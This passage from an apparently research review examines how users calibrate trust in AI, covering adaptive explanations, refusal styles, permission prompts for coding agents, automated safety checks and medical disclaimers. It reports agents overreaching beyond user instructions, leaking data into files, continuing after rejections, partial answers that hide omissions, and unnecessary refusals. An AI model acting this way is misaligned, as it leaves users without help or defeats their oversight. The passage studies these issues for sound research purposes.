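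Doctors' trust in the AI strongly predicted whether they accepted its diagnoses. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

In the pause experiment, people answering science questions had to wait ten seconds before giving a final answer whenever their trust was above 8. This reduced over-reliance and raised accuracy at those moments. The combined rate of over-reliance and under-reliance also fell, so the benefit outweighed any increase in correct advice being rejected. When trust was below 5, the researchers instead showed "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds before the advice, although the AI was doing no extra work. This message did not help. A delay seems to help when it gives people time to think about advice they have seen, but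 not when it is meant to make the advice seem more carefully considered.

### Explanations that depend on the user's trust

Srinivasan and Thomason also adapted explanations to users' trust. When trust was below 5, people saw reasons why the AI's answer might be right. When trust was above 8, they saw reasons why it might be wrong. The table shows the effects when trust was low or high and the person's first answer differed from the AI's.

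| | Reasons for the answer, when trust was low | Reasons against it, when trust was high |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted error | Rejecting right advice fell by 13% to 31% | Following wrong advice fell by 10% to 23% |
| Both errors combined | Fell by 9% to 38% | Fell by 19% to 36% |
| Final accuracy | Rose by 10% to 19% | Rose by 8% to 20% |

The ranges cover science questions with a well-calibrated AI, science questions with an overconfident one, and medical diagnoses. The combined total of the two errors fell, so people were not just accepting or rejecting more advice. The gains over all disagreements were smaller because trust was neither low nor high at most moments, and nothing changed at those moments.

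Showing the same kind of explanation every time worked less well. Constant supporting explanations lowered doctors' accuracy, and constant counter-explanations made people with high trust in the overconfident AI do worse than people who saw none. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who always saw supporting explanations stopped trusting them after seeing too many misleading ones. They also suspect that people examined counter-explanations less closely when these always appeared, which would fit habituation.

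The added time was considerable for such short questions. People who saw a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before giving their final answer, to encourage them to read it. Some of the benefit may have come from the wait, although people who saw the explanations every time also had to wait and did not improve as much.

The approach also worked with a real language model, a small version of Llama 3.1, on the science questions. When trust was low, people rejected 44.4% of the model's correct advice with adaptive explanations, compared with 65.1% without them. When trust was high, they followed 42.4% of its wrong advice with adaptive explanations, compared with 56.4% without them. Accuracy across these low- and high-trust moments rose from 58.4% to 67.8%. Each group had only 30 people, but this is one of the few methods that have reduced both kinds of error.

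Adapting explanations to a user's trust would be hard to build into a chatbot. Participants rated their trust after every problem and immediately learned the right answer, neither of which happens in an ordinary conversation. The researchers tried to estimate trust from other information, such as how often the AI had recently been right, but the best estimate correlated only about 0.5 with people's own ratings. None of the methods reliably detected moments of low or high trust. A chatbot that misjudged a user's trust could give a skeptical user more reasons to doubt a right answer, or an overconfident one more reasons to accept a wrong answer.

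Even a perfect measure of a user's trust would not show whether that trust was justified. Someone who rates their trust in an excellent AI at 9 out of 10 may be well calibrated, and showing them reasons against its answers could do more harm than good. A company could use the same method to win over skeptics whose doubts were correct. Srinivasan and Thomason warn against using it to manipulate people and recommend telling users that the system is estimating their trust.

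## Experiments on refusals

A refusal withholds an answer, whereas explanations, sources and pauses concern one that the user has already received. The withheld answer can't mislead anyone, and a refusal is much harder to overlook than a line of small print. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) describes how refusals could either raise or lower trust. A user may take an ethical refusal as a sign that the system is careful and follows accepted norms. Or she may find it unhelpful and feel suspected of something, especially if it calls her request inappropriate. A technical refusal, such as "I do not have access to real time data", implies no judgment of the user but may make the system look incompetent.

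Pasch compared technical and ethical refusals using 49,938 matchups from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see two models' responses to the same prompt and pick the better one or declare a tie. Ordinary responses won 36% of the time, technical refusals 16% and ethical refusals 8%. Ethical refusals won only 4% of their matchups against ordinary responses, while responses that raised an ethical concern but still attempted the task won 27%.

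People objected somewhat less to refusals when the request was clearly harmful. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 30% of the prompts that drew ethical refusals. Refusals won 11% of the matchups on flagged prompts and 7% on the rest. The unflagged prompts included lighthearted jokes and cheating in video games, so part of the penalty reflects refusals that were probably unnecessary. But a refusal can lose without being a mistake, since someone who wants dangerous instructions will prefer the model that provides them.

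### Partial compliance and other ways to refuse

In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people in the United States rated eight chatbot responses each, or 3,840 in total. The researchers compared a full answer with four kinds of refusal:

- **Flat refusal** declined in a few words.
- **Explained refusal** declined and gave a reason.
- **Redirection** declined but offered related, safer information.
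- **Partial compliance** gave general information without actionable detail, and did not mention that anything was missing.

The researchers wrote eight questions that seem harmless by themselves and assigned each participant a motive for asking each one. One question asked for classic jokes. Some participants were told to imagine that they were collecting the jokes for a coffee-table book, and others that they wanted to use them against particular groups. Each participant had a harmless motive for four questions and a malicious one for the other four. For some participants, the chatbot fully answered the harmless requests and refused the malicious ones. For the others, it did the reverse.

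The table shows how far ratings of each refusal differed from ratings of a full answer, in points on a seven-point scale.

| | Helpfulness | Satisfaction | Transparency | Ethical appropriateness | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | −3.68 | −3.45 | −2.63 | −2.36 | +2.85 |
| Explained refusal | −3.08 | −2.68 | −1.10 | −1.45 | +2.31 |
| Redirection | −2.79 | −2.74 | −1.77 | −1.71 | +2.27 |
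| Partial compliance | −1.42 | −1.41 | −0.94 | −0.62 | +1.11 |

People liked every kind of refusal less than a full answer, but partial compliance lowered ratings less than half as much as a flat refusal did on every measure. Explaining the refusal made it seem more transparent and appropriate, but did less to make it seem helpful.

Two earlier experiments also found that people particularly dislike a bare refusal. *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) compared four styles of denial: baseline, factual, diverting and opinionated. One experiment covered requests the model was technically unable to fulfill, and the other, requests its policies ruled out. People found the baseline style, a brief denial with no reason, the most frustrating and the least useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally appreciated the diverting style. Zheng and colleagues adapted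 three of their refusals from this work and added partial compliance.

### How much motive mattered

The assigned motive explained about 2% of the variation in helpfulness ratings and almost none in the other ratings. Zheng and colleagues conclude that developers should concentrate on writing better refusals instead of detecting bad intent. However, the average effect is small because two larger effects nearly cancel out. Adding up the terms of the paper's regression shows that people rated a flat refusal about 1.1 points more appropriate, and a full answer about 0.3 points less appropriate, when their assigned motive was malicious than when it was harmless.

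With all the regression's terms included, people were about 0.7 points more satisfied with a flat refusal when their motive was malicious. Motive made almost no difference to their satisfaction with partial compliance, so the advantage of partial compliance over a flat refusal was greatest for people with harmless motives, the ones whom a mistaken refusal hurts. The paper reports instead that people with malicious motives reacted more negatively to refusals, but this leaves out the term for whether the response suited the motive.

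The participants were also only playing a part, and Zheng and colleagues could not confirm that they kept to it. The researchers chose innocuous questions and screened every response, so the full answers contained nothing harmful. The preference for full answers even among participants playing malicious users is therefore less alarming than it sounds. The experiment also can't show whether partial compliance would keep dangerous details from someone who asked for them outright.

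### An answer that hides what it leaves out

Zheng and colleagues say partial compliance creates an illusion of compliance. One of their examples, a sentence about chemical processes that depend on "numerous environmental factors", sounds like an answer but contains almost nothing usable. People rated this approach about as transparent as a refusal with an explanation, although only the explained refusal told them that the chatbot was withholding something.

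Participants rated partial compliance 1.3 points less compliant than a full answer on the same seven-point scale, and a flat refusal 4.2 points less, so some probably noticed that the partial answer was thin. But nobody asked them whether they thought the answer was complete or whether they would look elsewhere. A user knows she still needs an answer after a flat refusal, but she may believe that a vague answer told her everything important. A response that gave the same general information and stated what it left out might be nearly as popular and less misleading, but the experiment did not include one.

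### How models refuse

Zheng and colleagues also classified the responses of nine models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models used partial compliance less often than the other kinds of refusal. Training is a likely cause. Developers often train a model to produce responses that score highly with a second model, called a reward model. The researchers tested six reward models, which often ranked partial compliance last among the refusals. Several gave flat refusals their highest scores when the user's motive was malicious.

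*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 200 harmful prompts on 16 more recent models, including GPT-5.3, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20. The models complied fully 17% of the time, complied partially 4% of the time and declined 77% of the time. A safety filter blocked most of the remaining requests.

Li and colleagues count a response as partial only if it delivers a recognizable part of what the user asked for. They count general information offered in place of the requested output as a refusal with an alternative, so their 4% figure does not measure partial compliance as Zheng and colleagues define it. Of the refusals, 39% included a substantive alternative of some kind, and 90% were explicit. Recent models may therefore give safer substitute help fairly often, but they usually make the refusal plain.

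Models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of their refusals, while those from early 2026 did so in at most 4%. Across all 16 models, 70% of refusals gave an ethical or legal reason, such as the harm the request could cause, and only 6% cited the system's own rules. Even for requests about suicide and self-harm, about 40% of refusals described the request as wrong in some way. Li and colleagues worry that this could add to a distressed user's shame, though they did not test how users react.

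Other requests produce less obvious refusals. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) asked models to repeat Wikipedia text about social issues. Newer models such as GPT-5 increasingly gave responses that implied some cooperation but did not do what the user had asked. A user who did not compare the response with the original text could miss this.

### What users do next

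A refusal prevents harm only if the user doesn't get the same dangerous answer elsewhere. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. Thirteen of the users had encountered refusals while seeking support.

The interviewees reacted in several ways. One user was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later decided it had been right. Another switched to Google's Gemini after ChatGPT refused. A third mentioned that alcohol made him more tired as he got older, and the chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice. He no longer felt it was on his side, and worried about what would happen to the information he had shared.

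One user preferred blunt refusals because she could recognize them. She described soft refusals, which change the subject while seeming to continue the conversation, as "camouflaged". Her complaint could also apply to partial compliance. It suggests that people who use a chatbot for months may judge soft refusals differently from people who rate one in an experiment.

These accounts can't show how common each reaction is. The interviews included only six users, all volunteers, and Tang and colleagues did not track what anyone did after a refusal.

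### Whether refusals raise trust in other answers

Most of these studies measure how much people like a refusal, which is weak evidence of whether their trust is calibrated. A refusal that annoys people could still make them appropriately careful with the answers they do get, and one that pleases them could make them trust the chatbot's other answers too much, a version of the implied truth effect.

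In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 Americans an AI's responses to 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. One group saw nine right answers and nine wrong ones. In the other groups, two or four of the responses were refusals, with or without a reason, and the rest were half right and half wrong.

People who saw refusals did not rate the remaining answers as more or less accurate than people who saw none did. Nor did refusals make them clearly better or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The similar ratings were appropriate because the refusals replaced equal numbers of right and wrong answers, leaving the rest no more reliable than before. A real system might decline mainly when it was likely to be wrong, and its remaining answers would then deserve more trust. The experiment can't show whether users would notice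 that improvement.

Participants were more satisfied with wrong answers than with refusals, even though they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the right ones. Giving a reason raised satisfaction with a refusal from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5 when there were two refusals, but only from 1.24 to 1.41 when there were four, and the smaller rise could be due to chance. Training a model on satisfaction ratings like these would teach it to guess rather than refuse.

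*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) measured how people used later advice rather than how they rated it. In the experiment, 455 people made eight financial decisions, answering each one alone before seeing an AI's response. For about half of them, the AI always gave advice. The others learned beforehand that their AI would give advice only when it was likely to help, and they saw "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers recorded how often people switched to the recommended option.

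| | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their financial skills highly | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The fall among everyone else was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two groups was. Averaged over all participants, acceptance was about 64% in both conditions. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the rise among self-rated experts to mental effort. They argue that these people tire of weighing advice against their own opinion, and that an AI that sometimes stays silent gives them a rest.

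Part of the rise may instead have come from self-rated experts growing impatient with the specific advice given. While one group saw "No advice available", the other received two recommendations that sometimes told people to swap one good option for another.

The advice was always sound, so the experiment can't show whether people would also have followed more wrong advice. The researchers chose at random when the AI would decline, so its refusals were unrelated to the quality of the advice it gave. Self-rated experts still became more willing to follow that advice after being told that the AI was selective, which is some reason for concern. A company could gain the same trust by falsely describing its chatbot as selective.

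In both experiments, the AI declined because it supposedly had no good answer, not because the request was dangerous. A literature search found no experiment on whether safety refusals make people trust a chatbot's other answers. A safety refusal would be weaker evidence that those answers are right, since a model that won't explain how to pick a lock may be no better at stating a drug dose. To find out whether users trust the answers more anyway, researchers could show people the same mix of right and wrong answers after either a safety refusal or an ordinary exchange, and record which ones they follow.

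## Permission prompts for AI agents

A permission prompt lets the user approve or reject an action that an AI agent proposes, whereas in a chatbot refusal the system rejects the user's request. The prompt appears before any harm happens, but it protects users only if they reject the harmful actions and approve the rest, sometimes dozens of times a day. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs software on the user's computer.

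### What the user sees and has to judge

An example in Anthropic's documentation shows a typical prompt. It describes the action as "Run the test suite", gives the exact command (npm test), and asks "Do you want to proceed?" The user has four options:

- "Yes" approves the command once.
- "Yes, and don't ask again" also saves a rule that lets similar commands run in that project without a prompt.
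- "Yes, and switch to auto mode" also hands later decisions to an automated check.
- "No" rejects the command. If the user adds a reason, the agent takes it into account and keeps working. Otherwise it normally stops.

Three of the four options approve the command, and two of those also reduce the number of later prompts. A saved rule is a bigger decision than a single approval, because it covers commands the user hasn't seen yet. Users can also write their own rules to allow an action, block it, or require a prompt every time. They can turn off nearly all prompts with a setting called bypass mode.

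To answer a permission prompt well, the user has to work out what the command will do, whether it belongs to the task, and how bad a mistake would be. The command may not make these things clear. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, give the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever the file setup.py contains. They studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, for example by deleting or overwriting them. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of these. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few reports involved both). These reports show ways that user review can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

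A clear request can also be wrong because of something the agent did earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, so the user can't see the problem without knowing what went into the file.

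In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Claude chatbot offered "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked" for each permission, but it still created an email draft without asking when "Needs approval" was selected. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action that needed permission and did not let users approve any in advance. Michael and Roesner conclude that commercial agents often force users to choose between frequent prompts and automated review that users can barely see or control.

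### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The company sees the high rate as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex.

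An approval rate is weak evidence of a reviewer's judgment unless researchers know which requests were bad. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 20 of them deserve rejection. A perfect reviewer rejects those 20 and approves 98%. A slightly overcautious reviewer who rejects the same 20 and ten harmless requests approves 97%. Someone who rejects 30 requests at random also approves 97%, but on average catches only 0.6 of the 20 bad ones. The agreement fraction in experiments on AI advice has the same limitation.

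Anthropic does not report what share of the prompts should have been rejected, though it thinks most were for safe, routine commands. The share could easily be below 3%, in which case users rejected more requests than they needed to. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how customers use its models, found that only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible. This is only weak evidence that bad requests are rare, because whether an action can be undone does not determine whether it should be approved.

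The company also points out that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, which shows that people don't accept everything the agent proposes. But a plan is a different kind of request, because it describes a whole piece of work in ordinary language and users can judge it by whether it matches what they want. The option for rejecting a plan, "No, keep planning", lets them ask for changes, so many rejections may be ordinary editing and have little to do with danger.

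Users' settings are better evidence that they find the prompts a burden. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands to run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. 62% of users had tried bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a command, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Some of these users may have been working in an isolated environment where the agent could do little damage, so turning off the prompts was not necessarily reckless.

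### One dangerous command among many prompts

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study to find out whether people notice a bad request. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which had no effect if approved. The company then ran the same commands through the automated check used in auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as too risky.

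| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

Human review added almost nothing to the automated check. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the check stopped alone.

Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop resembles the habituation that researchers have measured with security warnings. It may also partly reflect which testers were still answering by then, since those who got through that many prompts could have been fast clickers from the start. Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on.

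The setting may explain more, because testers were not working on their own projects and so had no files to lose and less idea of what a normal command would look like. They may also have assumed, correctly, that nothing harmful could happen in a test environment. For similar reasons, people ignored browser warnings more often in laboratory studies than in records of real use. The 13.6% figure is therefore probably too low for a developer whose own work is at risk, although it is hard to say by how much.

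Anthropic was justifying a new default setting for a product it sells, and it told customers that teams using auto mode completed about 25% more work, measured in proposed code changes. This commercial interest doesn't make the experiment wrong, but the company chose both the commands and the comparison. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, and Anthropic does not report how often testers rejected safe ones, so the results can't show how well testers distinguished dangerous commands from safe ones. The results also don't show how many safe commands the automated check would have blocked.

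Earlier results from Anthropic partly fill that gap. A previous version of the check blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for the company's own employees, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly classified the action as risky but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic wrote that for someone who already reviews every action carefully, switching to the automated check is "arguably a regression".

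The company also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model classified 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval as containing a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own settings and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they are not overall rates of harm.

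Willison finds it plausible that the automated check is better than constant approval, but pointed out that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves. According to Anthropic's documentation page *permission modes*, auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and is now the default for interactive sessions on every type of plan. Many users will therefore see far fewer prompts than the people who produced the 97% figure.

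### Everyday requests and standing rules

Most people who use agents for email or shopping can't read programming commands. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) reports an August test of 113 Americans from outside the software industry. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions described in plain language. Eleven actions, such as booking a ride to the airport, were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven, which Yan calls "overreach", went beyond those tasks, such as buying a lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

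One group approved or rejected each action. A second group had an automated reviewer, which let some actions through and asked the participant about the rest. The third group first set a standing rule for each of four categories of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. They could allow the whole category, be asked each time, or never allow it.

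| | Approve each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Seconds spent on rules and prompts | 142.1 | 120.0 | 128.8 |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action and 14.5 points less than automated review. The 14.5-point difference was no longer statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. Yan recruited extra people for the standing-rules group after the original random assignment, but the results were similar without them.

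The rules themselves let little overreach through. People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 at a prompt, and only 15 ran automatically. Choosing "ask" only postpones the decision, though it may feel cautious. In the same group, people approved 24 of 56 actions that, before the simulation, they had said they would never allow.

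It is unclear why this group approved so much. The people most opposed to an action may have blocked it with a "never" rule, leaving more permissive people to answer the prompts. But this can't explain the whole difference, because actions stopped by "never" rules also count toward the share of overreach blocked. Perhaps people who had set their own rules assumed that any request reaching them was acceptable. People in all three groups felt about equally in control, so asking users whether they feel in control would not have revealed the weaker protection.

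In Yan's study, people who approved each action blocked slightly more overreach than those with automated review, whereas Anthropic's automated check caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as its testers did. These results seem to conflict mainly because Anthropic's reviewer could block an action, while Yan's could only allow it or ask the participant. Yan's reviewer asked about all seven overreach actions, so people made the final decision on them in both groups. If it had blocked every action it asked about, it would have stopped all the overreach, along with three of the 11 necessary actions. Yan's results therefore don't show that people are better judges than an automated reviewer.

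The people in Yan's experiment still did much better than Anthropic's testers. Those who approved each action accepted 94.1% of necessary actions and 40.3% of overreach, a sensitivity of about 1.8, so they could tell the two apart fairly well. Several differences could have helped them:

- They read sentences such as "Read your recent bank transactions" instead of commands.
- Supervising the agent was their whole job, while Anthropic's testers were busy with coding.
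- More than a third of the requests were overreach, so they had frequent reminders to be careful. Anthropic's testers had only one planted command to catch, often after a long run of ordinary prompts.
- They answered at most 18 prompts, which leaves little time for fatigue.

What counts as a mistake also differs between the two experiments. The commands in Anthropic's experiment were clearly dangerous, but some people in Yan's may have found the agent's unassigned actions useful. In the group that approved each action, 88.2% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight and 35.3% let it add $12 of travel insurance, though neither action was part of the assigned task. The 59.6% figure may therefore understate how many unwanted actions people would stop.

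### Complacency or better-placed attention

Anthropic's usage study, published in February 2026, shows how people's supervision of Claude Code changes with experience. Roughly 20% of sessions ran with full auto-approval, meaning the agent never stopped for permission, among users with fewer than 50 sessions, compared with over 40% among those with about 750. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks something, or is stopped by the user.

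If experienced users had simply become complacent, they should interrupt less. Anthropic concludes that they supervise differently: they watch the work and step in when something goes wrong instead of approving each step. The agent may also have become more reliable, which would justify less checking. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

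But the rise in auto-approval may itself cause part of the rise in interruptions. A user who sees prompts can redirect the agent by answering "No", while one who has turned them off can only interrupt. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. And people who keep using Claude Code for hundreds of sessions may have trusted it more from the start, so the figures don't necessarily show that individuals changed.

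Users seem to interrupt agents mostly to get the work done properly. The most common reason, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical information or corrections, followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Stopping a dangerous action was not among the five most common reasons, which could mean that such actions are rare or that users don't notice them.

Watching also protects people less than a prompt does when an action is fast and permanent. The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, short enough to follow, but the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months. Few people will watch a screen for that long, and by the time they look, the agent may have permanently deleted a file. In software development, users can often test the result or restore an earlier version. Anthropic acknowledges that people may supervise agents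 differently in fields where results are harder to check.

The study rules out the simplest explanation, that people gradually stop supervising altogether. But to show that they direct their attention better, researchers would need to know which turns contained mistakes and whether experienced users interrupted those turns more often than other turns.

### Users' own reasons

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners how they handle permission requests. They interviewed 18 people between June and August, then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the detailed questions about permissions.

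In the survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. The researchers suspect the true share is higher, since people may not notice or admit that they have. Anthropic's tests also give some reason to doubt how carefully people read requests, although they involved different people and a less realistic setting.

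Several interviewees described approval fatigue. One had worried about permissions at first, but after many similar requests, "I stopped caring." Another said that prompts defeat the purpose of a fast tool if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". A third, describing a three-hour deadline, said, "I'm not going to read anything." Only the first comment clearly describes habituation. The others are about the time and effort of checking, which changing the look of a prompt would not reduce.

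People also said they check some requests more closely than others. More than three-quarters (76.6%) said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. Nearly everyone (98.1%) was more willing to let an agent read files without changing them. Of the same group, 61.7% said they would never grant access to sensitive data, and 56.1% said they would never give an agent full administrative control of a computer.

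People often supervise agents before or after the prompt. Of the respondents, 50.5% set limits in advance, such as folders the agent can't touch, and 52.3% check the finished result. While the agent is working, 69.2% sometimes interrupt or redirect it, but 40.2% said they sometimes let it run with little monitoring. These answers fit Anthropic's view that people can supervise without approving every step, but they are self-reported, so they can't show whether people catch the actions that matter.

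Even a carefully considered rejection may not be enough to enforce a user's limits. After one interviewee rejected several requests, the agent stopped asking but continued the task. The interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the limits behind those rejections. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users choose between rejecting one action and ruling out the whole approach. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue or time pressure.

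### Prompts that explain the consequences

Hossain and colleagues tested whether better information helps people choose. Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe, using one of four kinds of prompt. The first gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also included the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's actions. The fourth used the same facts as the third but connected the relevant steps in a plain statement of the consequence. In the invoice example, this statement showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, but not whether this broke the user's instructions.

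The sensitivity and bias figures are again calculated from the published rates.

| | Short description | Exact details | Full log | Stated consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved safe requests | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Approved unsafe requests | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.26 | 1.45 | 1.60 | 1.77 |
| Response bias | −0.75 | −0.56 | −0.35 | −0.19 |
| Median seconds per decision | 16.3 | 23.4 | 38.6 | 33.2 |

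People who saw more information approved far fewer unsafe requests and only slightly fewer safe ones. They became warier, but also better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones. Most of the improvement came from adding information, and the further gain from stating the consequence could be due to chance. When the problem depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with either the log or the statement.

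The statements in the experiment were always correct, whereas a real product would have to generate them and would sometimes get them wrong. Unsafe requests are probably also much rarer in practice. If people behaved the same way when only 20 of 1,000 requests were unsafe, they would approve about 11 of the 20 with the short description and about five with the stated consequence. With the stated consequence, they would also reject about 139 safe requests instead of 82 and spend roughly nine hours deciding instead of four and a half.

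Few users would accept that for every command, but it could be worthwhile for the small number that are hard to undo. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should show whether an action is reversible and ask for extra confirmation when it isn't. An automated check could handle the routine requests. In Yan's experiment, however, people who saw 10 prompts instead of 18 didn't block more overreach, so showing fewer prompts may not be enough unless the remaining ones make the consequences clear.

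## Chat logs and surveys of ordinary use

People who only ask a chatbot questions seldom see a permission prompt. They are more likely to see a warning, either in a fixed notice on the screen or in the answer itself, such as a statement that the model is not a doctor. Researchers have counted how often models add such medical disclaimers, and have used chat logs and surveys to study how often people question or check a chatbot's answers. This evidence is closer to ordinary use than most of the experiments, but it rarely shows which answers were wrong.

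### Medical disclaimers in chatbot answers

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 common patient questions to models released between 2022 and 2025, asking each question three times. They counted a disclaimer only if the model said it was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice, so telling the user to see a doctor did not count.

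By this definition, 26.3% of answers from the 2022 model had a disclaimer. The average fell to 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. These averages depend on which models the researchers included. The 2022 figure comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo alone, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which added disclaimers to 57.2% of its answers, probably accounts for most of the 2024 figure. But the rate also fell from one model to the next at the same company. OpenAI's went from 26.3% with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% with GPT-4 and zero with GPT-4.5, and Google's dropped to 2.1% with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

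Sharma and colleagues also tested models on 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin, and report that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The second figure doesn't fit their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash added disclaimers to 26.9% of its answers about mammograms, 68.8% about X-rays and 26.0% about skin, while the other three models from 2025 almost never did. A plain average across the four models is about 10%, so disclaimers on images roughly halved.

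The researchers used the companies' APIs, which leave out any notice that a company shows in its own chat interface. A ChatGPT user could therefore get an answer with no disclaimer and still see "ChatGPT can make mistakes" underneath.

Other researchers have found far more warnings, largely because they counted advice to see a doctor. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) sent 227 real patient queries to four models in July 2025 for *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked ten chatbots about back pain through a web browser in November 2025 for *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*. For the largest count, *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) collected 35,055 answers to mental health questions from 41 models and recorded disclaimers separately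 from advice to see a professional.

| Questions | What counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Common patient questions, 2025 models | Statement that the AI is not a doctor | 0.97% |
| Mental health, 41 models | AI or medical disclaimer | 11.2% |
| Mental health, 41 models | Advice to see a professional | 85.4% |
| Back pain, ten chatbots | Either | 82.8% |
| Real patient queries, four models | Either | Over 99% |

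Recent models seldom write that they are not doctors, but they usually tell the user to see one. The 11.2% figure doesn't show that disclaimers are coming back, because mental health questions also drew more disclaimers than most other topics in the earlier study. Flathers and colleagues also wrote a third of their prompts as if a clinician were asking about a patient, and a clinician has less need for the disclaimer or the referral.

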